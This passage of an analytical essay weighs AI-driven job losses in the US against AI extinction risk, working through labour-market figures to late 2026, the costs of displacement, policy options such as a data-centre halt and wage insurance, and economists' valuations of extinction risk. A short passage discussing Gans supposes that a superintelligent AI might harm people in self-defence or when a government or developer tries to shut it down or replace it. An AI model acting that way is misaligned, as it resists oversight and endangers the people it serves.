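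A construction halt would stop companies from adding to this debt, but it might also bring on the crash, because lenders expect repayment from data centres that the companies could no longer finish.

The strongest objection is that a bubble is no evidence against the danger of extinction or mass automation. Scherer himself accepts that a crash is likely even if AI proves transformative in the long run. Internet shares collapsed in 2000, but the internet went on to change most industries. To dismiss the two dangers, he needs his other claim, that AI cannot do what its makers say, and that claim looks much weaker now. One of his main examples is a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19 per cent slower. Since then, as Arvind Narayanan has acknowledged, many software companies have come to rely on AI for nearly all their code.

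The writer Rutger Bregman used to agree with people who called AI a con. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) now argues that they have been wrong about its progress for more than a decade, while a small group whose predictions sounded insane has repeatedly been right. This is a good reason to distrust another prediction that AI is about to stall, but a weaker reason to believe predictions of extinction, because forecasting what AI will be able to do is different from forecasting what it will do to people.

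### Four ways to rank the two problems

People who disagree about whether jobs or extinction should come first often use different criteria. They may be judging urgency (how soon someone has to act for the action to work), severity (how bad the harm would be), probability (how likely the harm is) or tractability (how much of the harm a given effort would prevent).

Suppose a government can assign a team of experts to one problem for a year. All the figures here are invented.

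| Criterion | Job losses | Extinction | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Layoffs start in one year; a remedy takes one year | Danger arrives in ten years; a remedy takes eight | Job losses |
| Severity | 2 million people lose their jobs | 8 billion people die | Extinction |
| Probability | 90% | 1% | Job losses |
| Tractability | The team could prevent 5% of the losses | The team could remove a thousandth of the risk | Job losses |

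Job losses come first on three of the four criteria. But severity, probability and tractability multiply, so counting wins is misleading. For job losses, the expected benefit is

2,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 90,000 jobs saved,

and for extinction it is

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 80,000 deaths avoided.

Most people would prefer to avoid 80,000 deaths. If the team could remove only a hundred-thousandth of the risk, the number avoided would fall to 800 and many people would choose the jobs, even though the probability of extinction is 1 per cent in both cases.

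Urgency affects which problem to work on first more than it affects how valuable the work is. In the table, the government could spend a year on job losses and still have time to work on extinction risk. If the danger were only eight years away, it would have to start on both immediately. Mollick's phrase "already going to happen" is about urgency and probability, and doesn't establish that job losses are the more severe problem or the easier one to solve.

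There is some evidence against him on tractability. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks over the next five years, both if governments and companies carried on as usual and if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The experts' average probability of a catastrophe from misalignment was about 17 per cent without those efforts and 9 per cent with them. For inequality and unemployment, it was still 11 per cent with the efforts, and this risk was not among those with the largest falls.

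The study does not compare unemployment with extinction directly, because its definition of a catastrophe included any financial loss above $100 billion. Two million workers who each lost $50,000 in wages would reach that. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the risks which fell furthest may have started higher, with more room to fall. But on these estimates, ordinary precautions would remove nearly half the danger from misaligned AI, so by Mollick's own test of where action would help, legislators have reason to spend time on that danger too.

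## The US labour market up to December 2026

Arguments about AI and American jobs usually rely on one of three figures. Unemployment in November was 4.0 per cent, which is low. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that employers attributed to AI, a small number in a country with roughly 160 million payroll jobs. White-collar employment is 1.5 million below its old trend, which sounds like the start of a crisis. All three can be correct because they measure different things, but none shows how many people AI has harmed.

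### Low unemployment and little hiring

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one) that is looking for work. People who give up looking are no longer counted in the labour force or as unemployed, so the rate can fall without anyone finding work. That may have happened in November. The rate fell to its lowest since January 2025, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). Economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. The labour force shrank by 178,000 that month (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*).

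Weak hiring doesn't prove that AI is displacing workers. Employers added an average of 71,000 jobs a month in 2026, few by the standards of earlier years. But net immigration is very low, so the country needs fewer new jobs. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough, by most estimates, to keep unemployment from rising. A single month's figure is also unreliable. The government first estimated that employers added 60,000 jobs in September and now puts the number at 3,000.

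### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs covers May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. It includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, keeps its own tally of announced cuts. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 of them in May, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. Cameron gives the firm's total of AI-attributed cuts for the first ten months of 2026 as 121,401, so May accounted for nearly a third. Extrapolating from either May or October alone would therefore be misleading.

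An employer's stated reason for layoffs can mislead in either direction. Some executives use AI as an excuse, as Scherer suspects, while others may replace people with software and blame the economy. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm raised another possibility in April, that even where AI isn't doing the work, the money that used to pay for the job is going to AI. If a company dismissed staff to pay for chips, AI would have caused the layoffs without automating the work.

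The larger problem is that many jobs are lost without a layoff. Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks, ten of whom leave each year. It buys an AI system and stops replacing them. After three years it has 70 clerks, but it has dismissed nobody and added nothing to Goldman's count. The 30 applicants who would have filled those jobs never got an interview, and they may not know that AI was involved.

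Goldman used a model to estimate the overall effect and, as of June, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. That is more than twice the average rate in the layoff count, but at that pace losses would take more than seven years to reach a million.

### The missing 1.5 million

The largest figure, a shortfall of about 1.5 million white-collar jobs, comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million. They say that most of the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar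 employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

This method can find harm that a layoff count misses, but it cannot identify the cause. The gap is the difference between the actual number of jobs and a line on a chart, so anything that pushes employment off the line contributes to it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree. The timing also suggests other causes, at least at first, because the decline began only months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had done much with it.

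The size of the gap depends heavily on the line too. If white-collar employment would have grown just a quarter of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019, even without AI, the expected number of jobs after seven years would be lower by about

33.4 million × 0.0025 × 7 ≈ 0.6 million,

and the gap would shrink from 1.5 million to 0.9 million. A slowdown that small could easily come from an ageing population or lower immigration.

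### Young people in exposed occupations

A better way to isolate the effect of AI is to compare workers in what economists call "exposed" occupations, where AI could do or speed up many of the tasks, with workers in other occupations. In November 2025, researchers at Stanford found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers since late 2022. Employment of older workers and of people in unexposed occupations had not changed (Tawil 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*, Carnegie Endowment). An August 2026 update estimated that employment in the young, exposed group was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been (Faisal 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*).

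Interest rates alone don't easily explain this pattern, because they should also have reduced hiring of young people in unexposed jobs. It is what one would expect if AI does the routine work that employers used to give beginners. Molly Kinder, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, said in April that she no longer needed anyone for the basic research she used to give students and recent graduates, and had once done herself. But the comparison between exposed and unexposed jobs is imperfect, because software is an exposed occupation and software companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic. Companies that have hired too many people often stop recruiting beginners first.

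Other researchers have found little effect. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale compared how fast the mix of occupations across the whole labour market had changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed when computers and the internet spread. It found no discernible disruption. Most economists still saw little evidence of disruption in April 2026, according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania said AI had not yet hit the labour market, "but I think it's coming".

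The Stanford and Yale findings are compatible. Suppose two million young people would normally work in the most exposed occupations. A fall of 16 per cent would be 320,000 jobs. That would be a severe loss for that group but only 0.2 per cent of all payroll jobs, so a study of the entire workforce could easily miss it.

The evidence of harm has grown since then. Goldman said in August that AI's drag on hiring was "clearly visible" but limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October a memo from the bank described effects in finance, telecoms and administrative services as well as technology, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Goldman also finds that industries which use more AI tend to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. That is only a correlation, and Wilkins warns against blaming AI alone. He cites a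 report in which people who used AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than people who didn't. (Busy people may simply be more likely to use it.)

Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI is widespread, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026. Across the whole economy, the share hardly changed. The effect on young office workers therefore looks real, but the total so far is more likely to be hundreds of thousands of jobs than millions.

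### How large it could become

Forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly AI will change work. Tawil sorts them into three loose camps. The "alarmed", such as Dario Amodei and Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. The "patient", such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades. The "excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work for people than it removes.

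The camps disagree about when AI will do most work tasks reliably and how quickly employers will adopt it. Those alarmed about job losses have good evidence about AI's ability. OpenAI built a test from real professional tasks that took people seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's 83 per cent of the time. Adoption is slower. About a quarter of American workplaces use AI, and those that do are not necessarily replacing workers with it. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab, points out that many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have switched to computers.

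The other question is whether enough new work will appear. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one employee to watch them. That employee handles more sales than a cashier did, but customers don't buy more groceries, so three jobs are gone. Employment can grow instead if a lower price makes customers buy much more. Legal advice might work like this, since many people who need a lawyer can't afford one, though AI might also do the extra work.

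For a working paper published around the start of April 2026, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and his colleagues asked economists what they expected over the next five and 25 years. Most expected somewhat faster growth but no great break with the past. If AI improved rapidly, which they thought unlikely but plausible, they expected much faster growth, more inequality and the loss of millions of jobs. People who work in the AI industry gave broadly similar answers, according to Oman Observer. In November METR estimated that Anthropic had made two years' progress in one, which suggests that rapid improvement is now more likely than it was in April.

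Goldman expects a "low-hire, low-fire form of full employment" in 2027, with more displacement in the years after, Cameron reports. The bank warns that the full effect of AI may not be apparent until there is a recession. In earlier recessions employers cut routine jobs sharply, especially after a productivity boom, and did not bring them back. Displacement could therefore rise slowly for several years while the economy grows and companies learn to work with fewer people, then jump when a recession leads them to dismiss the workers they no longer need.

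Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is confident that "AI will not bring mass unemployment". He estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of the economy, including government, universities, healthcare and non-profits, will be very slow to change. He therefore expects AI to raise annual growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent, he said in a speech reported in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026). After ten years, the economy would be about 5 per cent larger than without that increase, which fits gradual adjustment much better than a collapse in demand for labour.

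Cowen's argument covers only half the economy, however. If the other half changed quickly, its workers would need jobs in schools and hospitals, which are slow to change partly because they are slow to hire or reorganise. Cowen also expects most people to end up in jobs very different from the ones they planned on, and thinks lost status will hurt more than lost income. He thinks lawyers, consultants and financiers are most at risk.

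*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimates that about 11 million American workers (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is among the lowest-paid 40 per cent of the workforce, mostly in office support, retail and transport. The report projects that the economy will create more jobs than automation replaces, but that only about one worker in seven could move with little or no retraining. The 11 million figure covers automation and other long-term changes as well as AI, so it is not a forecast of AI layoffs, but it does show that ten million displaced workers is a plausible number to plan for.

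### What losing a job costs

The best-known estimate of how much laid-off workers lose in earnings comes from *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter. They used Social Security records to follow men who lost a job in a mass layoff after holding it for at least three years. Over the next 20 years, the men lost an average of 1.4 years of pre-layoff earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. Both figures give less weight to later losses.

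For a worker who earned $60,000 a year, an invented but fairly ordinary salary, the smaller loss is

1.4 × $60,000 = $84,000.

One million such workers would lose $84 billion in total. Ten million would lose $840 billion if they lost their jobs gradually enough for unemployment to stay low.

The total would be much higher if it happened all at once. The American labour force is about 170 million people, and about seven million of them are already unemployed. Ten million more would push the rate to around 10 per cent. Each worker would then lose

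2.8 × $60,000 = $168,000,

and the total would be $1.68 trillion, or about 5 per cent of a year's national output. Ten times as many displaced workers would therefore lose twenty times as much, because they would all be competing for the same vacancies. This is a strong reason to care about the speed of automation as well as its eventual extent.

Early evidence suggests that AI layoffs also do lasting damage. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and over affected most. For the worker in the example, five weeks' pay is less than $6,000, so if the total loss is anywhere near $84,000, most of it must come from lower earnings in later years.

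The sum excludes graduates who never get a first job, because they have no previous earnings to multiply. It also excludes pay cuts for people who keep their jobs, poor health, family strain and the lost status that worries Cowen. The men in the study could usually look for similar work at another company, whereas AI might reduce demand for a skill everywhere, which would make the loss larger. The sum also omits the gains from AI, such as cheaper services for customers and new jobs for other people. It therefore measures the harm to displaced workers, which governments could partly compensate for, rather than the net effect on the economy. Economists also put a money value on extinction risk, so the two harms can at least be compared in the same unit.

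### What a construction halt would do for workers

A halt would protect an office worker's job only if it made AI more expensive than employing the worker. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $60,000 a year and an AI system that does the same work costs $6,000. The price of AI would have to rise tenfold before the employer preferred the clerk. A halt might eventually raise prices that much if demand kept growing, but probably not in its first year or two. It would do more for workers whose AI replacement is only slightly cheaper than they are or needs a lot of computing power.

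Higher prices caused by a halt could also discourage the wrong uses of AI, deterring those that help people do their jobs before those that replace them. A company that saves $54,000 by replacing a clerk can afford to pay more for computing power, but one that gives each employee an AI assistant worth a few hundred dollars a year might cancel it.

A halt would hurt construction workers first. Goldman estimates that employment in construction linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, up from 212,000 in June. Lichtenberg warns against comparing this directly with the 208,000 layoffs. The layoff figure is a count of dismissals over three and a half years, while Goldman's figure is an estimate of extra jobs at a single time. The construction jobs end when the building is finished, so a halt would bring forward losses that many of these workers face anyway.

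A rough comparison is still possible. Suppose, very generously, that a halt stopped all of the 11,000 job losses a month that Goldman attributed to AI in June. It would take

319,000 ÷ 11,000 = 29 months

for the jobs saved to equal the construction jobs at stake. If a halt stopped a tenth of the losses, it would take 24 years. The calculation would look better for a halt if displacement grew quickly, as Goldman expects after 2027, or if electricians soon found other work. With unemployment at 4 per cent many of them probably would, though perhaps not at data-centre wages.

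The wider effects of a halt are harder to predict. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 per cent of national output, and a halt would remove much of that spending. Some of it goes on imported equipment, so American workers would lose less than the full amount, but a sudden stop could still help to cause a recession. Going by the earlier recessions that Goldman describes, employers would then replace people with software, and the halt would have caused the layoffs it was meant to prevent. But a halt could also help other parts of the economy. Inflation is persistent and the Federal Reserve is expected to raise interest rates again, so less spending on data centres could ease borrowing costs and leave more workers and money for other building, such as housing.

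Rules on how employers use AI would slow displacement more directly than halting data-centre construction. Cameron describes an analysis by Korinek and Era Dabla-Norris in which "regulatory friction" and public scepticism prevent AI from spreading everywhere and keep its effects on work "manageable". For instance, a law requiring a person to decide every insurance claim would protect claims staff however cheap computing power became. It would also make insurance more expensive, but it would not put the electricians who build data centres out of work.

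### Helping workers directly

Governments can also let automation go ahead and compensate the people it harms. The main proposals help different people:

| Policy | A clerk who loses a job to AI | A graduate who never gets a first job |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Helps if the next job pays less | No help, as there is no old wage to insure |
| Unemployment benefit | Helps for a limited time | Often no help, as many new graduates don't qualify |
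| Retraining | Helps if suitable jobs exist | Helps if suitable jobs exist |
| Lower taxes on employing people | May save the job | May create a job |
| Publicly funded jobs | Offers new work | Offers a first job |
| Construction halt | Helps only if AI becomes expensive enough | Helps only if AI becomes expensive enough |

Wage insurance pays a worker part of the difference between an old wage and a new, lower one. If the $60,000 clerk took a job at $45,000 and the government covered half the gap for two years, the clerk would receive $15,000. That is less than a fifth of the estimated lifetime loss, but it would cost only $15 billion for a million workers, and it rewards people for taking a job quickly. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, provides some evidence that this works. In an American scheme for older workers who had lost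 jobs to foreign trade, those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total. Tawil recommends pilot schemes now, because wage insurance would be useful whichever camp is right.

Wage insurance only works if displaced workers can find another job. Korinek makes the same objection to the existing safety net, which governments designed to carry people through temporary shocks, whereas this one might be permanent. If the demand for labour collapsed, people would need a lasting income that did not depend on work, paid for by taxes on the companies and investors who gained. Paying $20,000 a year to ten million people would cost $200 billion annually, compared with $7.5 billion for the wage insurance in the example. The present scale of displacement hardly justifies spending that much, but a government could pass the law in advance and have payments start only if employment fell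 below a set level.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, opposes relying on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, so that employers keep competing for staff. This would clearly help young people, who need experience as much as money. But it would suit some displaced office workers badly, because a 55-year-old accountant may not want to look after the elderly or be trained to do it.

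Tax changes could also make employers less keen to replace people. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65 per cent on most wages, or $4,590 on a $60,000 salary, and usually pays for health insurance too. Using AI incurs neither cost. Shifting some of this burden onto profits would slightly reduce the incentive to automate. That might change the decision where a person and a machine cost about the same, but it would not save the job of a clerk whose replacement costs $6,000.

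Darrell West of Brookings expects the new Democratic Congress to propose hiring incentives and more education and training, Xinhua reports. Training is easier to agree on than hiring incentives, but existing schemes are often slow and underfunded. Ramírez and colleagues find that about 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A displaced clerk who could learn one of those jobs with three months' practice may have to study for two years before applying. Relaxing some of the requirements could therefore help more people than another training course.

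## What reducing the risk is worth: calculations by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner

If AI displaced ten million American workers during a slump, they might lose about $1.68 trillion in earnings. Comparing that loss with the danger of extinction requires putting a dollar value on a small chance that everybody dies. Economists already put a dollar value on small risks of individual deaths, and governments use it to decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth building.

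The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. American agencies use a figure of about $10 million on this basis. It doesn't mean that anyone would accept $10 million to die.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied the method to AI. At $10 million a life, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculated that avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth

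1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person. That is more than a year of American output per head, which is about $85,000. It sounds unaffordable, but the $10 million covers all the years a person has left, typically 40 or so. If the danger lay within the next two decades, the sum would come to roughly 5 per cent of income a year. The calculation gives no weight at all to future generations, so a person can accept it while caring only about people alive today.

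### The comparison with Covid

Jones uses the pandemic to show that such sums are not absurd. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, and the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, mostly because people stayed at home. Many experts think the chance of a catastrophe from AI within a decade is at least 0.3 per cent, so a country that gave up that much for Covid might reasonably give up a similar amount to reduce the risk from AI.

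Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have paid 28 per cent of GDP to avoid all Covid deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent.

Another difficulty is that the 0.3 per cent counts the deaths that occurred despite precautions, whereas the 4 per cent was spent on preventing other deaths, which nobody could count. Covid therefore shows that a country will pay heavily to avoid death on a large scale, but not how much it will pay per life saved.

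### From a price to a budget

Knowing what it is worth to remove a risk doesn't settle how much to spend, because the money might not remove much of it. Jones's model has people choose what share of their income to spend on safety over ten years, after which humanity either survives or doesn't. His baseline assumes that:

- the probability of extinction is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything;
- safety work can remove at most half of that;
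- spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 percentage points.

The risk that remains is then

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ˣ,

where x is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Each further year of GDP removes half of what the previous one left.

On these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Halving the starting risk lowers optimal spending to 8.3 per cent of GDP. If people also care about one future generation the size of the present one, it rises to 29.5 per cent.

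Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with random ones. For example, the starting risk varied between 0 and 2 per cent, and the value of a life between $5 million and $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. Spending at least 1 per cent was worthwhile in 65 per cent of the runs, which is what Jones means by most scenarios. The best amount was zero in 33 per cent of the runs, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed a starting risk of up to 10 per cent, the share of runs that justified spending at least 1 per cent rose to 86.5 per cent.

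These recommendations are hard to reconcile with valuing a life at $10 million. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It reduces the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which at $10 million a life is worth $33,000 a person. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to compare ten years of spending with the value of a life as though it were one year of spending. If all ten years are counted, the best choice under the baseline assumptions is to spend nothing, because even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

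That is a serious problem for the model's percentages, but the $100,000 doesn't depend on them. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 a person. It would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by

$8,500 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.085 percentage points,

or less than a tenth of a 1 per cent risk. Under Jones's baseline it would achieve only about 0.03 points. So the case for spending 1 per cent of GDP holds if safety work is at least two and a half times as effective as he assumed, which is quite possible. Nobody has measured it, and Jones chose his figure for illustration.

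### Asteroids and useful machines

Judith Chevalier, an economist at Yale, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. But in *Existential AI risk* (2025), she questions whether people value avoiding extinction at $10 million per person, and looks at what governments spend on another threat to the whole planet.

By her estimate, the United States had spent or committed about $3 billion on defence against asteroids, including a 2022 mission that successfully changed an asteroid's path. She guesses that this halved the danger of a strike fatal to the country or a large part of it, from 2.4 in a million a year to 1.2 in a million. Over ten years that is a reduction of 12 in a million for each of 340 million people, or about 4,080 expected deaths. The implied price is

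$3 billion ÷ 4,080 ≈ $0.75 million a life,

a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

The public shows some concern about asteroids. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by Chevalier, only 9 per cent of adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. She suggests that people may truly regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge.

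People may also spend little on safety because it is cheap. If deflecting an asteroid costs $3 billion, nobody has to spend $30 billion, however much they value their lives. Chevalier avoids this problem only by assuming that ten times the money would have bought ten times the safety, and she acknowledges that it might not have. The $0.75 million figure is therefore better evidence of what Congress is likely to pay than of what it ought to pay.

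Chevalier's point about who benefits is harder to answer. When Americans stayed at home during the pandemic, they mainly protected themselves and their neighbours. If the United States makes AI safer, everyone on Earth benefits, so other governments have a reason to let Americans pay. She fears the problem would be worse if the United States restrained AI development itself, because poorer countries that want the economic gains might take more risks and cancel out the reduction.

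The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones and Chevalier at the same conference, was less worried. He thinks AI's value explains why countries aren't slowing it down and is also a reason to expect humanity to survive. People have no reason to threaten something so useful to them, he argues, so a superintelligent AI would have no reason to kill them in self-defence, which he takes to be the usual fear. The danger would arise only once the AI had stopped being economically valuable. Gans still wants people to take the risk seriously, and he worries more about malicious people using AI before it reaches that stage.

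His argument covers self-defence but not an AI that takes resources people need. He also treats "us" as a single customer, although a superintelligence that most people valued could still face a government that wanted to shut it down or a developer that wanted to replace it with a newer model. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) complains, much as Gans does, that work like Jones's takes for granted that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. The complaint is fair, and anyone who doubts that it would harm people can use a lower probability in the calculation.

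The fact that companies are not slowing down is poor evidence that the gains exceed the risk, because a company keeps much of the profit from a more powerful model but bears only a tiny part of the danger, which falls on everyone. Jones points this out and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

### When a trillion-dollar halt breaks even

The same prices can be applied to a construction halt. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. If a halt cost the country $1 trillion, it would break even when it cut the probability of extinction by

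$1 trillion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.03 percentage points.

That is equivalent to avoiding 100,000 expected deaths, at a cost of about $2,900 for each American.

The next table gives illustrative values for a halt at four levels of starting risk, assuming it removes either a hundredth or a tenth of that risk. The last column gives the share of the risk that a halt costing $1 trillion would have to remove to break even.

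| Starting risk of extinction | Value if a halt removes a hundredth | Value if a halt removes a tenth | Share it must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $3.4 billion | $34 billion | More than all of it |
| 0.1% | $34 billion | $340 billion | 29% |
| 1% | $340 billion | $3.4 trillion | 2.9% |
| 10% | $3.4 trillion | $34 trillion | 0.29% |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.01 per cent has no reason to support the halt on these grounds, even if it worked perfectly. At 10 per cent, a halt would be worthwhile even if it barely reduced the risk. Between these estimates, the answer depends on how much of the risk a halt removes. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should support a halt that removes a tenth of it but oppose one that removes a hundredth.

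The table has no row for a halt that raises the risk. Such a halt would have a negative value, possibly as large in magnitude as the positive figures.

The $1 trillion is a round figure, and the true cost could be much higher or lower. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, points out that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere, so the lost investment overstates what a halt would cost. But a long halt might delay medical advances or faster growth worth far more than the data centres themselves. If the halt cost $10 trillion, it would have to cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile.

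Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, thinks people worry too much about the investment in AI. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) puts the stakes of advanced AI in quadrillions or quintillions of dollars and says a loss of trillions has "too few zeros" by comparison. He is right about the relative sizes. But his quadrillions include AI's possible benefits as well as its possible harms, and the value of survival counts in favour of a halt only if the halt makes survival more likely.

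The job losses also look small on this scale. At $10 million a life, the $1.68 trillion that ten million workers might lose in a slump equals the value of reducing the probability of extinction by about 0.05 percentage points. Anyone who wants to rank jobs first would have to argue either that no available policy could reduce the risk by that much or that $10 million is the wrong value.

### Does the value of one life scale up to everyone?

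The threshold depends heavily on the value placed on a life. At Chevalier's $0.75 million a life, the halt would have to cut the risk by 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.03. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a much lower value from a 2004 book by the legal scholar Richard Posner, who assumed $50,000 a life and put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. At $50,000, the halt would have to cut the risk by almost six percentage points, which only someone with a high p(doom) could expect. Counting the other 7.7 billion people in the world would lower the threshold to far below 0.03 points.

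There is also a limit to what people can pay. The $10 million figure is based on small risks, and a person who would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death can't pay $1 million to remove a one-in-ten chance. The largest figure in the table, $34 trillion, is more than the United States produces in a year. This limit hardly matters near the break-even point, because most American households could come up with $2,900 per person if they had to, especially over several years.

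Multiplying by the population also gives the same result whether people die separately or together. A disease that is certain to kill one American in every hundred and an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of killing all of them would each cause 3.4 million expected deaths, so the calculation puts the same price on avoiding either. But families, towns and the country would carry on after the disease, and many people would pay more to avoid the AI risk, which could leave nobody alive. Others might pay less, since, as Chevalier notes, philosophers don't all agree that extinction is bad.

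Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give an economic reason to treat extinction differently from individual death, which is that having children partly insures people against their own deaths but not against extinction. In their model, the threat of extinction makes people more impatient. If the world may end in ten years, anything that pays off in 20, including work on safety, is worth less today. They conclude that the greater the threat of extinction, the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it, even though the lack of insurance might suggest that people should be especially keen to prevent it. If real people behave like this, low spending on safety is a poor guide to how bad they think extinction would be.

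### Should tiny probabilities drive policy?

If the starting risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent and the other assumptions stay the same, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero, so his method doesn't justify a large budget for every conceivable extinction risk. The first row of the break-even table gives a similar result.

Calculations like these become a problem when enormous stakes make up for a tiny probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to eight expected deaths. If the same disaster would also prevent the births of a hundred trillion future people, the expected loss rises to 100,000 lives, which at $10 million each would justify the government spending $1 trillion to avoid it. Philosophers use the term "fanatical" for this kind of reasoning, in which a large enough disaster can outweigh any weakness in the evidence.

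Sebastian Benthall, who writes the blog Digifesto, makes a related complaint in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026). He breaks a risk into three factors: the hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. The exposure could be every human life until the sun burns out. The hazard is just "AI", which he thinks is a politically powerful word but not a precise one. His criticism is strong against a number given with no account of what would go wrong, but weaker against someone like Evan Hubinger, who has in mind a specific failure, superintelligence that its developers cannot align.

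A low probability isn't enough reason to ignore a danger. NASA puts the chance of an asteroid strike that might end civilisation at roughly one in 700,000 a year, and few people object to the agency looking for asteroids. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, but a one-in-700,000 estimate for AI would be a guess, and the true figure could easily be a thousand times higher.

Ordinary safety rules also involve tiny probabilities, but statisticians can later check whether they saved lives. If a car-safety rule cuts each American's chance of death by one in a million, it will save about 340 people. If a halt cuts the probability of extinction by one in a million, it also avoids 340 expected deaths, but it will almost certainly save no one, and nobody will ever be able to check its effect. A government can learn from its mistakes over thousands of road-safety decisions, but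 it gets at most one chance to learn about extinction.

That makes even the direction of the effect hard to establish. Suppose an official thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that a halt would lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 45 per cent chance that it would raise it by the same amount. The expected reduction is

0.55 × 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.01 points,

which is worth $340 billion, much less than the halt costs. A slight change of opinion, to 70 and 30 per cent, would take the figure to $1.36 trillion and reverse the decision. No existing evidence could justify such fine distinctions.

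Money is also limited. According to the table, a plan that removed a tenth of a 0.1 per cent risk would be worth $340 billion. Paying that much for each of about 85 such plans would use up the entire GDP, and people could easily propose that many, each for a different way the world might end. A government therefore needs a standard of evidence before it applies this calculation to a risk. For instance, it could require a mechanism that experts in the field take seriously and some reason to believe the remedy would work.

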